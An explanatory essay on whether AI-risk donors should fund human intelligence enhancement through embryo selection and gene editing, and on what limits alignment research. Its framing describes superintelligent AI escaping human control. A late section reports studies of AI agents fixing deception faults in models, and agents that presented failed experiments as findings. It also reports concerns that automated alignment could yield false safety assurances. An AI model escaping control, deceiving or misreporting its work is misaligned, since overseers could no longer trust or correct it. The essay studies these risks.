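# Funding human intelligence enhancement from AI-risk budgets

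## What is proposed, and what the money would otherwise do

Intelligence enhancement is any deliberate method of raising a person's cognitive ability above what it would otherwise have been. Parents, doctors and investors pursue it for reasons such as preventing disease or giving a child an advantage. A small group of researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI supports it as a way to reduce those dangers. They believe that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. They argue that the people now alive may not be able to work out how, but that people of much greater ability might.

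The proposal is to move part of AI-risk budgets, the money donors have set aside to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, into human intelligence enhancement. Donors already fund alignment research, which is the technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They also fund AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that make AI development safer. The proposal is narrower than the claim that enhancement is good. Someone may welcome more intelligent children but think that parents and investors should pay for enhancement, while someone else may support it only because it lowers the risk of extinction.

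### The advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on alignment long before the subject had much of a following. Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an online supplement, and one entry in it, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, states the proposal briefly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are not intelligent enough for a researcher's belief that he has solved alignment to be good evidence that he has, though they do not think the problem is unsolvable. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they had found the way to make gold. People usually survive that sort of error, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that with superintelligent AI they would not. They think researchers "one or two steps" beyond Albert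 Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would still make mistakes but might stop being systematically overconfident.

Many AI researchers hope that AI systems will solve the alignment problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human scientists cannot would be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would share everyone else's brain architecture and basic social motives.

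They call enhancement "a highly leveraged option that deserves a lot more investment and exploration", but say in the same passage that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They present it as the most promising of several options and add that they are not experts in the biotechnology. They also reject it as a way to win a race. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so they argue that governments must first shut down frontier AI development. By their reasoning, a grant would be useful mainly if that shutdown happens.

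Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has changed careers. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the mathematician spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the alignment problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which has no connection with the university, to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. In *New cause area*, written under his username TsviBT (2026), he gives his time on alignment as about a decade and says that more resources for it would "basically" not help at present.

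According to its fundraising page, the Berkeley Genomics Project wants to speed up strong enhancement in order to reduce existential risk. It therefore wants to speed up the genetic engineering of embryos, eggs and sperm, which it considers the only strong method likely to work soon. Benson-Tilsen and his co-founder, Rachel Reid, publish technical roadmaps, argue the ethics in public and run events. Benson-Tilsen told Undark (2026) that one goal of a three-day meeting was to get investors talking to companies and scientists talking to entrepreneurs, while interested parents learned the science.

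His fullest account of why enhancement would help is the essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. He credits Yudkowsky as one source of the idea and then applies what philosophers call the reversal test. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He grants that this is not proof. The argument also addresses only the direction of the effect, not its size, timing or cost.

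The essay also describes ways that enhancement could reduce AI risk other than through alignment research. If millions of very able people were already curing diseases, companies would have a weaker excuse for building dangerous AI. More capable AI developers might see the danger sooner. If many evidently brilliant people warned against the technology, it would be harder for others to keep building it. Benson-Tilsen later wrote a second part on how enhancement might make matters worse, and says he is unsure.

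Other advocates started from the same worry. In a widely read 2023 essay quoted by Mother Jones, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who later founded a company in the field, wrote that everyone's life may depend on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" can learn to control AI.

### What AI-risk money buys now

An alignment grant typically pays for a salary, a fellowship or computing time. The researchers it supports study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, test models for deception or dangerous skills, or design ways for people to check the work of systems more capable than they are. Other grants pay to train newcomers or for mathematics with no immediate application, such as the theory of how a reasoning system could keep its goals stable while it changes itself.

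Governance grants pay for lawyers, policy analysts and campaigners who draft bills, study how inspectors could verify an international agreement on AI, write standards for outside audits and explain the risks to officials and the public. In early 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its own research. That fits the order Yudkowsky and Soares propose, in which the halt comes first and enhancement follows.

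Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large AI-risk donor, has also begun to fund enhancement. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which estimates that it will distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Half will go to a main round and smaller sums to tracks on freedom and fairness in the use of AI. A new round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" has $2–4 million, about a tenth of the total and the same amount as new rounds for climate change and for animal welfare. The fund's stated reason is that enhancement offers people another way to keep pace with AI. It expects to announce recommendations by the end of November 2026. Benson-Tilsen is one of the round's recommenders but does not have the final say. He told applicants in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) that he had little interest in projects whose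 best plausible result was a small gain.

### The IQ scale

Advocates usually state gains in IQ points. Test makers set the average score of a reference population at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. On a bell-shaped curve, about 68 per cent of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. The score reflects a person's rank in the population, so someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100.

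Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (October 2024) sets the target at seven standard deviations above the average, an IQ of 205, or one person in about a trillion. Among eight billion people, the bell curve predicts about eight above six standard deviations and, in all likelihood, nobody above seven. No test can measure such a score; the figure only extends the scale beyond the people used to calibrate it. He thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. He calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability, and he also wants wisdom, judgement and creativity, which are harder to measure and so harder to raise.

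### The methods, and which of them exist

Embryo selection is already on sale. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of each one and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and nobody alters any DNA. *How to Make Superbabies*, a February 2025 essay, says that a company called Heliospect had been quietly offering such rankings, including for predicted intelligence, for about two years. Another company, Nucleus, sells IQ predictions for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF, according to *Mother Jones*. The gain is small, because a couple chooses among a few siblings who resemble one another. *Mother Jones* cites a 2019 calculation in the journal *Cell* that put the average gain from screening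 five embryos at 2.5 IQ points. Nucleus replies that the science has advanced significantly since then.

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that the change passes to descendants. The gene therapies doctors now use alter cells in a patient's liver or blood, and those changes are not inherited. No clinic offers germline editing, and Mother Jones lists Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States among the jurisdictions that prohibit it for reproduction. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. According to KQED, he went to prison for it. He had altered one gene, but intelligence depends on a very large number of variants across the genome, most of them poorly understood, so an editor would have to make many changes in one embryo without damaging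 it.

Scientists are trying to turn blood or skin cells into eggs, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. This would remove the limit on the number of embryos, so a couple could choose among hundreds or thousands. The process is not available for people. Benson-Tilsen says the main obstacle is giving the cell the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active. He estimates that if laboratories could also put cells in a dish through repeated rounds of genetic reshuffling and selection, with no births in between, they could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000.

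He converts that figure into IQ as follows. Existing scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which he rounds down to one ninth. The square root of one ninth is one third, so the trait should move about a third as far as the score does, by 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points. An average couple's child would then have an expected IQ of about 150. For the same couple to reach seven standard deviations with scores of that accuracy would take 21 standard deviations of selection, so the target depends on better scores, unusually able parents, luck among many births, or some mixture of these. The calculation also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far outside the range found in living people. Rafe Kennedy, a donor to the Berkeley Genomics Project, wrote on its fundraising page that this assumption probably breaks down if pushed too far.

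Advocates use the term reprogenetics for these reproductive technologies, which let parents make genomic choices for their children. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no strong method exists. Proposals include editing genes in adult brain cells, implanting electrodes to add connections within or between brains, and transplanting neurons. Benson-Tilsen objects that gene-editing tools are hard to deliver to the brain and damage DNA, and that many of the relevant genes act in childhood. His optimistic ceiling for the gain from editing is two or three standard deviations. Present brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while he thinks a large effect would need more than a million, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Drugs, sleep and brain training may help people work closer to their full ability, but he does not expect them to increase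 it.

### How donors compare grants

Grantmakers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, judge a problem by its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness, which is how few resources it receives relative to its size. Suppose a woman has $500 to make her town safer. House fires injure four people a year there, and the town spends $1,000 a year on smoke alarms; doubling that would prevent a quarter of the injuries. Traffic injures 20 people a year, and the town spends $100,000 a year on road safety; doubling that would prevent half. Her $500 would fund half of the doubling for alarms or a two-hundredth of the doubling for roads, so it would prevent roughly half an injury if spent on alarms and a twentieth of an injury if spent on road safety. Traffic is the more important and more tractable problem, but her money would prevent ten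 times as many injuries if spent on alarms because the town spends so little on them.

The sum needs two corrections. A marginal grant is the next grant a funder could make after funding the best existing options, so the woman should ask what another $500 of alarms would do once the most dangerous houses have theirs. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If the fire brigade was about to hand out the same alarms next month, her gift buys one month of protection, plus whatever the brigade does with the money it saves.

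In a December 2025 appeal to donors, the Berkeley Genomics Project applied the three-part test to its own field. It ranked enhancement among the top few priorities for reducing existential risk from AI and called tractability hard to judge. It answered "No and yes" on neglectedness, because genetics and reproductive medicine are large fields but few people work on the steps between today's techniques and strong enhancement.

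### The argument in six premises

To justify funding human intelligence enhancement, a donor with an AI-risk budget has to accept something close to each of the following claims, though no advocate sets out the case in exactly this form. Most of the claims are matters of degree. A donor who thinks one of them has a one-in-five chance of being true should cut the expected value of the grant by four fifths, but the grant may still be worth making.

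1. Ability limits alignment research. Advocates hold that ability is the binding constraint, the one input whose increase would raise output most while more of the others would do little. If the field lacks time, money or access to the newest models instead, abler people would add less.

2. Enhanced people would arrive in time. The enhanced cohort is the first sizeable group of people whose ability an enhancement method has raised. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years between birth and useful research, on top of the years needed to develop the method. Whether that is soon enough depends on a person's timelines, meaning their probability distribution over when AI matches or exceeds human ability, and on whether governments impose a pause.

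3. A dollar buys more risk reduction here than in a marginal alignment or governance grant. The comparison needs a common unit, and the usual one is the basis point of risk: 0.01 percentage points of the probability of existential catastrophe. It also has to be a net figure, since some enhanced people might go to work building the AI systems that the donor fears.

4. Others will not pay. Enhancement shares much of its science with the prevention of inherited disease, which attracts parents and investors who have no interest in AI risk. Where they would have paid anyway, the donor's counterfactual impact is at most some gain in speed.

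5. Existing talent is no cheaper substitute. Many people of exceptional ability are alive now and do not work on alignment. A donor could try to find, train and hire them, and they are already grown up.

6. The funder's side costs do not outweigh the gain. Many people associate the genetic selection of children with eugenics. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post, a commenter called huw wrote that reopening the subject endangers effective altruism's credibility in global health and drives away people from groups that eugenicists persecuted. Benson-Tilsen answered that reprogenetics can be firmly anti-eugenic, and that whether a social movement could make outsiders see the difference was a question he had not thought about much.

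## Is intelligence what holds alignment research back?

The first premise of the case for funding enhancement is that a shortage of ability is what most limits alignment research. To test this, a donor has to distinguish that shortage from others the field may have.

### How to recognise a binding constraint

Suppose a laboratory needs one technician and one machine for each blood test, and it has five technicians and three machines. It can run three tests at a time. Hiring a sixth technician would not raise that number, but buying a fourth machine would raise it to four. Machines are the binding constraint until the laboratory owns five of them, and after that technicians are.

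Let P be the probability that researchers find a reliable alignment method before the world needs one, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs, such as ability, time and computing power. Input i is the bottleneck when ∂P/∂xᵢ, the gain in P from a little more of that input, is large and the gains from the other inputs are close to zero. In a laboratory where each test needs one unit of each of two inputs, the number of tests equals the smaller supply. Research allows some substitution, because one scientist may learn from ten experiments what another learns from a hundred. Ability can therefore partly make up for scarce computing power, and both can limit progress at once.

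The output here is P, which can stay the same even as a field publishes more papers every year. It also matters whether greater ability would only speed up the work or is necessary for it to succeed at all. If ordinary researchers would solve alignment in sixty years and enhanced ones in twenty, a donor could instead fund governance work to try to gain the extra forty years. But extra time alone would not help if ordinary researchers would never solve it.

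| Possible constraint | What we should see if it binds |
|---|---|
| Raw ability: the general problem-solving power that IQ tests approximate | Abler researchers make headway on problems where others make none, and extra money, staff and computing power do not help the others |
| Time | Researchers broadly agree on the next steps and make steady progress, but too many steps remain |
| Computing power | Researchers have a queue of promising experiments that they cannot afford to run |
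| Access to frontier models, the most capable systems, which outsiders usually cannot inspect or retrain | Employees of AI companies solve problems that equally able outsiders cannot |
| Research taste: skill at choosing questions and dropping dead ends | Technically strong people do competent work on questions that matter little, and choose better after years with a good mentor |
| Feedback from experiments | Progress is quick wherever researchers have a reliable score to improve, and slow or disputed elsewhere |
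| Companies' willingness to use what researchers find | Useful methods exist and companies ignore them |

These signs overlap because a researcher gets stuck whether she has no way to test her ideas or isn't able enough to have good ones. The two cases look the same to other people, and often to the researcher herself.

### The shortage of ideas

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that humanity is short of ideas. Nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) so that it pursues the goals its makers intend, how to persuade nearly everyone to leave it unbuilt for a century, or how to stop its development by other means. He reasons that all three need better ideas, and that having ideas takes brainpower.

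More intelligent people might also have better ideas for building dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that good outcomes take more understanding to achieve than bad ones, just as it is easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to draw usable energy from it. He adds that people trying to make AI powerful can fail many times and learn from each failure, whereas people trying to make a very powerful AI safe may not survive their first serious mistake. Most engineering relies heavily on trial and error. Where that is too dangerous, people have to rely on theory and foresight, which he thinks depend more on intelligence.

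Narrow targets do not by themselves require exceptional people. Safe air travel is a narrow target, and engineers reached it largely by investigating crashes. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore depends on the claim that alignment allows only one attempt, which is partly a matter of degree. Researchers can test today's models without killing anyone, but they disagree about how much they can learn from such tests about a future system that could escape human control. If they can learn a great deal, they can correct their mistakes as they go, and exceptional ability is less necessary.

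The lack of a solution also doesn't show which input is missing. Benson-Tilsen's years of work on alignment are better evidence. He thinks more resources would hardly help, which is what we should expect if ability were the constraint. But he and his colleagues at MIRI worked largely on theory, with few ways to test their ideas, and that lack of feedback could have left them just as stuck.

Even if part of alignment needs someone of rare intelligence, the rest may not. Claude Shannon worked out the mathematical theory of information largely alone. The Apollo programme was in many ways harder for a society to accomplish, but few of the roughly 400,000 people it employed needed Shannon's gifts. Alignment might need one new theory that only a handful of people could find, followed by years of engineering that many people could do, or it might be nearly all engineering.

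Benson-Tilsen's reversal test is more general. He assumes that risk would be no lower at any general level of human intelligence below today's, and that today's level is not the one where risk is lowest. It follows that risk would be lower at some higher level, but not that it would start to fall straight away. Risk could rise while enhancement produces modest gains and many of the abler people join AI companies, and then fall once some people are able enough to solve alignment.

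A sceptic can also reject the premise that less intelligence would not reduce the risk. A less able humanity would probably have taken longer to invent computers, and might have had more time to prepare its institutions for AI. Benson-Tilsen's only answer to this is "No". The test would also support increasing many other inputs. Having fewer AI policy experts would not reduce the risk, and today's number is unlikely to be ideal, so having more would probably reduce it. A donor who accepts both conclusions still does not know which input is scarcest.

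He also replies to people who worry that enhancement would supply AI companies with talent. If society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, he says, that is a hard problem that may need more brainpower to solve. This could be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because any failure can then count as a sign that people were not intelligent enough. A donor needs cases in which abler people succeeded where others with the same money, time and tools failed.

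### Researchers under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to explain why the field was not making progress on what he regards as its central problems. He compares most of its researchers to a drunk man who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months working on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realises that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob chooses an easier question and has results after a few months, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When this happens across the field, most people end up doing what is easy, whether or not it is useful. He also thinks that many newcomers glimpse a hard problem, see nowhere to start and turn away without quite noticing.

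His remedy is to recruit more able people. Student groups in the effective altruism movement had become the main way into the field, and he thinks they drew fairly typical science and engineering students from fairly typical universities. He says people need to be at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc" to make progress on the hard problems. He has tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

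Wentworth's account describes several constraints on alignment research. Alice and Bob differ mainly in how funders respond to visible results, and a smarter Alice who still had nothing to show after six months would lose her funding too. The technical knowledge takes years of study, but people can acquire it without enhancement. Many thousands of people already have the ability of a physics postdoc. If Wentworth is right that this is the level needed, hiring some of them would be cheaper than enhancing people's intelligence.

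His evidence is also weak. He assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. As evidence that physicists do better, he says they see footholds where others see a blank wall, and gives the audience at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example. But seeing a foothold is a feeling of progress, which Yudkowsky and Soares's alchemists also had.

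Later reviewers on the site where Wentworth published the essay disagreed about it. One wrote that he was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was people sensibly choosing problems they could solve, and that in any field most work is poor and a few people do the good work. A more sympathetic reviewer thought his account of newcomers who turn away was insightful, but that people with well-developed curiosity could do excellent alignment research without aiming directly at the central problem.

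### Knowing when one is wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would be better at recognising their own mistakes. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they point out that Einstein arrived at general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Most scientists keep a favourite theory until experiments force them to drop it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who no longer do this, so that "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

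In *AGI Ruin*, his earlier list of obstacles to alignment, Yudkowsky does not claim that any of them would be impossible for ordinary human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. He objects that they will have neither. On this view, alignment research lacks time and feedback, and enhancement would help researchers manage with less of both. Someone who thinks that governments could secure the time, or that experiments on weaker models could provide the feedback, can accept everything on the list and still doubt that enhancement is necessary.

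The hope also assumes that people become better judges of their own ideas as they become more able. Einstein is some evidence against this, because he spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that did not work. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they expect the change one or two steps beyond Einstein, but nobody can check this because nobody has ever lived at that level. Embryo selection and germline editing would also raise whatever the genetic scores predict, which today is IQ test scores or years of education. Neither measures how well people know the limits of their own ideas.

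### What very able people produce

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, reviewed five decades of research on how achievement varies among very able people, much of it from their own Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. The study identifies children who do well by the age of 13 on the SAT, an exam that American universities use for admissions, and follows them for decades. The children are tested this young because most of them would score near the maximum at 17.

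Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent for their age, into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, the top group was much more likely than the bottom group to have doctorates, scientific publications, patents and high incomes. The bottom group still did far better than the general population, in which about 1 per cent of people hold a patent and under 2 per cent hold a doctorate. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

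Education does not explain the whole difference. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent in ability for more than 25 years. Among those with the same highest degree, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their maths score at 13. According to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, researchers have found the same pattern within the top 1 per cent both in random samples and in groups like this one, whose members came forward through talent searches.

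Lubinski and Benbow describe two groups of children who scored among the top one in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning, nearly all with estimated IQs of 160 or more. Of the 320 in their own study, 44 per cent earned a doctorate, 15 per cent held a patent and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. Among 259 similar people from a Duke University programme, the figures were 37, 9 and 4.3 per cent. These rates are far above normal, but more than nine in ten people in each group did not become tenured researchers at such universities. Some became lawyers, doctors or executives. A donor who wants alignment researchers has to expect an enhanced cohort to enter a similar range of careers, unless something draws its members to alignment.

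People with lower childhood scores can do as well if they are later selected for other qualities. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people whose childhood scores were in the top one in 10,000 with 586 students enrolled in leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful. The graduate students were also very able, but their universities had chosen them for interest, preparation and persistence as well as test scores.

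Across the whole population, ability predicts creative achievement only weakly. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.16 from a large pooled analysis, or 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measurement. For scientific achievement the uncorrected correlation was 0.19, so differences in ability account for less than 4 per cent of the differences in achievement. Most of the pooled studies relied on the same questionnaire, in which people describe their own achievements, and the analysis left out gifted samples. Like Lubinski and Benbow, Wai and Brown find little support for a threshold.

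A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. If the 0.19 correlation holds at all levels of ability, people seven standard deviations above average in ability, which is Benson-Tilsen's target, would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in scientific achievement (7 × 0.19). Most would be good scientists but not great ones. If achievement follows a bell curve, though, about one in 300 of them would be at least four standard deviations above average in achievement, compared with about one in 32,000 people overall. A cohort of 3,000 would be expected to contain about ten such scientists, as many as an ordinary population of 320,000. This calculation extends a relationship measured among ordinary people far beyond the range where anyone has tested it, and the correlation may weaken there. The true correlation may also be higher than 0.19, as Wai and Brown expect.

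There is some evidence that doing well in certain subjects requires a minimum level of ability. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* cites an earlier study of undergraduates at one American university. No student who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the maths part of the SAT had an average grade above 3.5 out of 4 in physics and maths courses, though students with lower scores did well in other subjects. Alignment might have a similar threshold, but a great many people score above 600, and the study does not show whether harder problems require more ability than anyone now alive has.

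The best-known evidence that ability stops mattering at the top concerns pay. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the military's compulsory conscription test. According to the abstract, pay and ability were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, professor and judge were also unrelated to ability.

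The Swedish data are weaker evidence against enhancement than they look. As Terviö points out in *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, how able people with a given income are on average is a different question from how much people with a given ability earn on average. Only about one person in 740 is three standard deviations above average in ability. If such people were ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top 1 per cent of earners, they would still be only about one in 74 of those earners and would barely move the group's average. A funder of enhancement needs to know how raising people's ability changes their output, and the studies of precocious children come closer to answering that. The Swedish data also covered only men in one country and only cognitive skills, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) noted, and salary is a poor measure of research. The data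 do suggest that, among successful people, something other than ability decides who rises furthest.

This research supports a moderate version of the premise. On average, people who score higher on ability tests produce more patents and papers, with no sign of a ceiling within the range the tests can measure. But inventors and scientists can learn from reviewers, customers or experiments whether they are right. The studies contain almost nothing about problems where nobody can tell for years whether an answer is right, which are the problems advocates want enhanced people to work on.

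### What might bind first

Many alignment researchers think progress comes mainly from experiments on real models. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older but still clear statement of this view, criticises the theoretical work of a former head of alignment at OpenAI. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, came from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably progress in the same way.

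An example from *AGI Ruin* can support either side. Each artificial neuron uses a small formula that sets how strongly it responds. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve, which weakened the learning signal as it passed through many layers. A much simpler rule, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works far better. Yudkowsky argues that simple solutions can stay hidden for decades, and that the first people to build superintelligence will have to manage without them. Someone who thinks experiments matter more can reply that a bright teenager could understand the better rule. On this view, the field needed someone to try it and machines large enough to show the difference, and extra IQ points might not have saved much time.

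Alignment could also be too hard for enhanced people, since nobody knows how much ability it needs. Enhancement would make the difference only if alignment needs more ability than anyone now available has, but no more than enhancement could produce. If it needs less, recruitment or training would be enough. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations would cover a wider range of difficulty than a gain of one or two, but it is also more speculative.

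Companies and governments may limit progress before either of these does. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts the second's views as company policy. Even Wentworth's harshest reviewer agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. If that incentive is strong enough, a company might ignore a correct solution that would slow it down, no matter how capable the people who found it were.

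Yudkowsky and Soares put a halt first, so the value of enhancement in their plan depends on the chance of a halt. Suppose that alignment can be solved only during a halt, that the chance of a halt is 10 per cent, and that enhancement would raise the chance of success during one from 20 to 50 per cent. Enhancement would then raise the overall chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent. Raising the chance of a halt from 10 to 25 per cent, with today's researchers, would have the same effect. If the chance of a halt were already 25 per cent, enhancement would add 7.5 percentage points instead of three. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that enhancement and a halt each make the other more valuable. A donor who thinks a halt is very unlikely should therefore value enhancement much less than its advocates do, even if he agrees with them about how much ability matters.

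### Whether AI agents can supply the missing ability

A newer objection is that AI systems may provide research ability long before any enhanced child could grow up. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this with the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and got a score from several public tests. The agents shared their results and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers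 kept one further test for each fault entirely hidden from them.

The agents' methods improved the score on that hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans were paid $150.

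Chen and colleagues do not call this a fair contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Their other comparison is more informative about research taste. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, neither human ability nor human taste seems to be scarce. Chen and colleagues write that progress was "bottlenecked by human researcher time", and cheap agents relieve that shortage.

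They also had Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, spend about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Only Anthropic had that early version, so lack of access to frontier models limits some alignment research.

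All of this depends on having a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without one, using two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded what it produced.

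Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents lacked judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and then presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they were not held back by a lack of money.

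AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims and seldom changed the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Newer models have also appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The existing results still help identify the constraint, because the same model succeeded when it had a reliable score to improve and failed when it had to decide what counted as an answer. This fits the sign for feedback in the table above better than the sign for raw ability.

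Much of alignment work has no score to show whether it succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), considers a hypothetical programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. At every step, someone has to estimate the probability that the new system is safe to use. They can't find out by releasing it, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at this sort of judgement, so the programme could produce a convincing but false assurance even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

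One difficulty in alignment research is combining evidence. Suppose ten tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous system. All ten will miss it once in ten billion cases if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. AI agents with the same training data are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can check. Training agents to win human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

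AI labour therefore removes the constraint only on tasks where researchers can score the result. On those tasks, agents are already cheaper and faster than the people in Chen and colleagues' comparison. On other tasks, the constraint becomes human judgement about what to measure, which results to believe and when the evidence is good enough to proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced people would have a quality close to this, so a narrower version of their case still holds. Abler judges might follow arguments that today's experts cannot, and might notice a shared assumption behind ten reassuring studies, but they would still lack a reliable way to find out whether they had been right.

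Present experts have not yet reached that limit in the cases anyone has tested. The researchers who graded the agents' papers spotted the faults easily. Months of work on the same questions had qualified them to do so, and that work does not require an IQ of 200. Machines may also help human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues discuss scalable oversight, which means methods for breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but they say existing methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies could train agents on the verdicts of a reliable AI reviewer. But both papers they studied were bad, so they cannot tell whether their AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

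The change also affects how many enhanced people a donor should want. Yudkowsky and Soares have many researchers in mind. If AI agents do most of the experiments and people only judge the results, a few dozen exceptional judges might be enough. That would make a small group of enhanced people more useful, but it would also make it easier to fill the same posts with the best judges already alive.

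## Could enhanced people grow up in time to matter?

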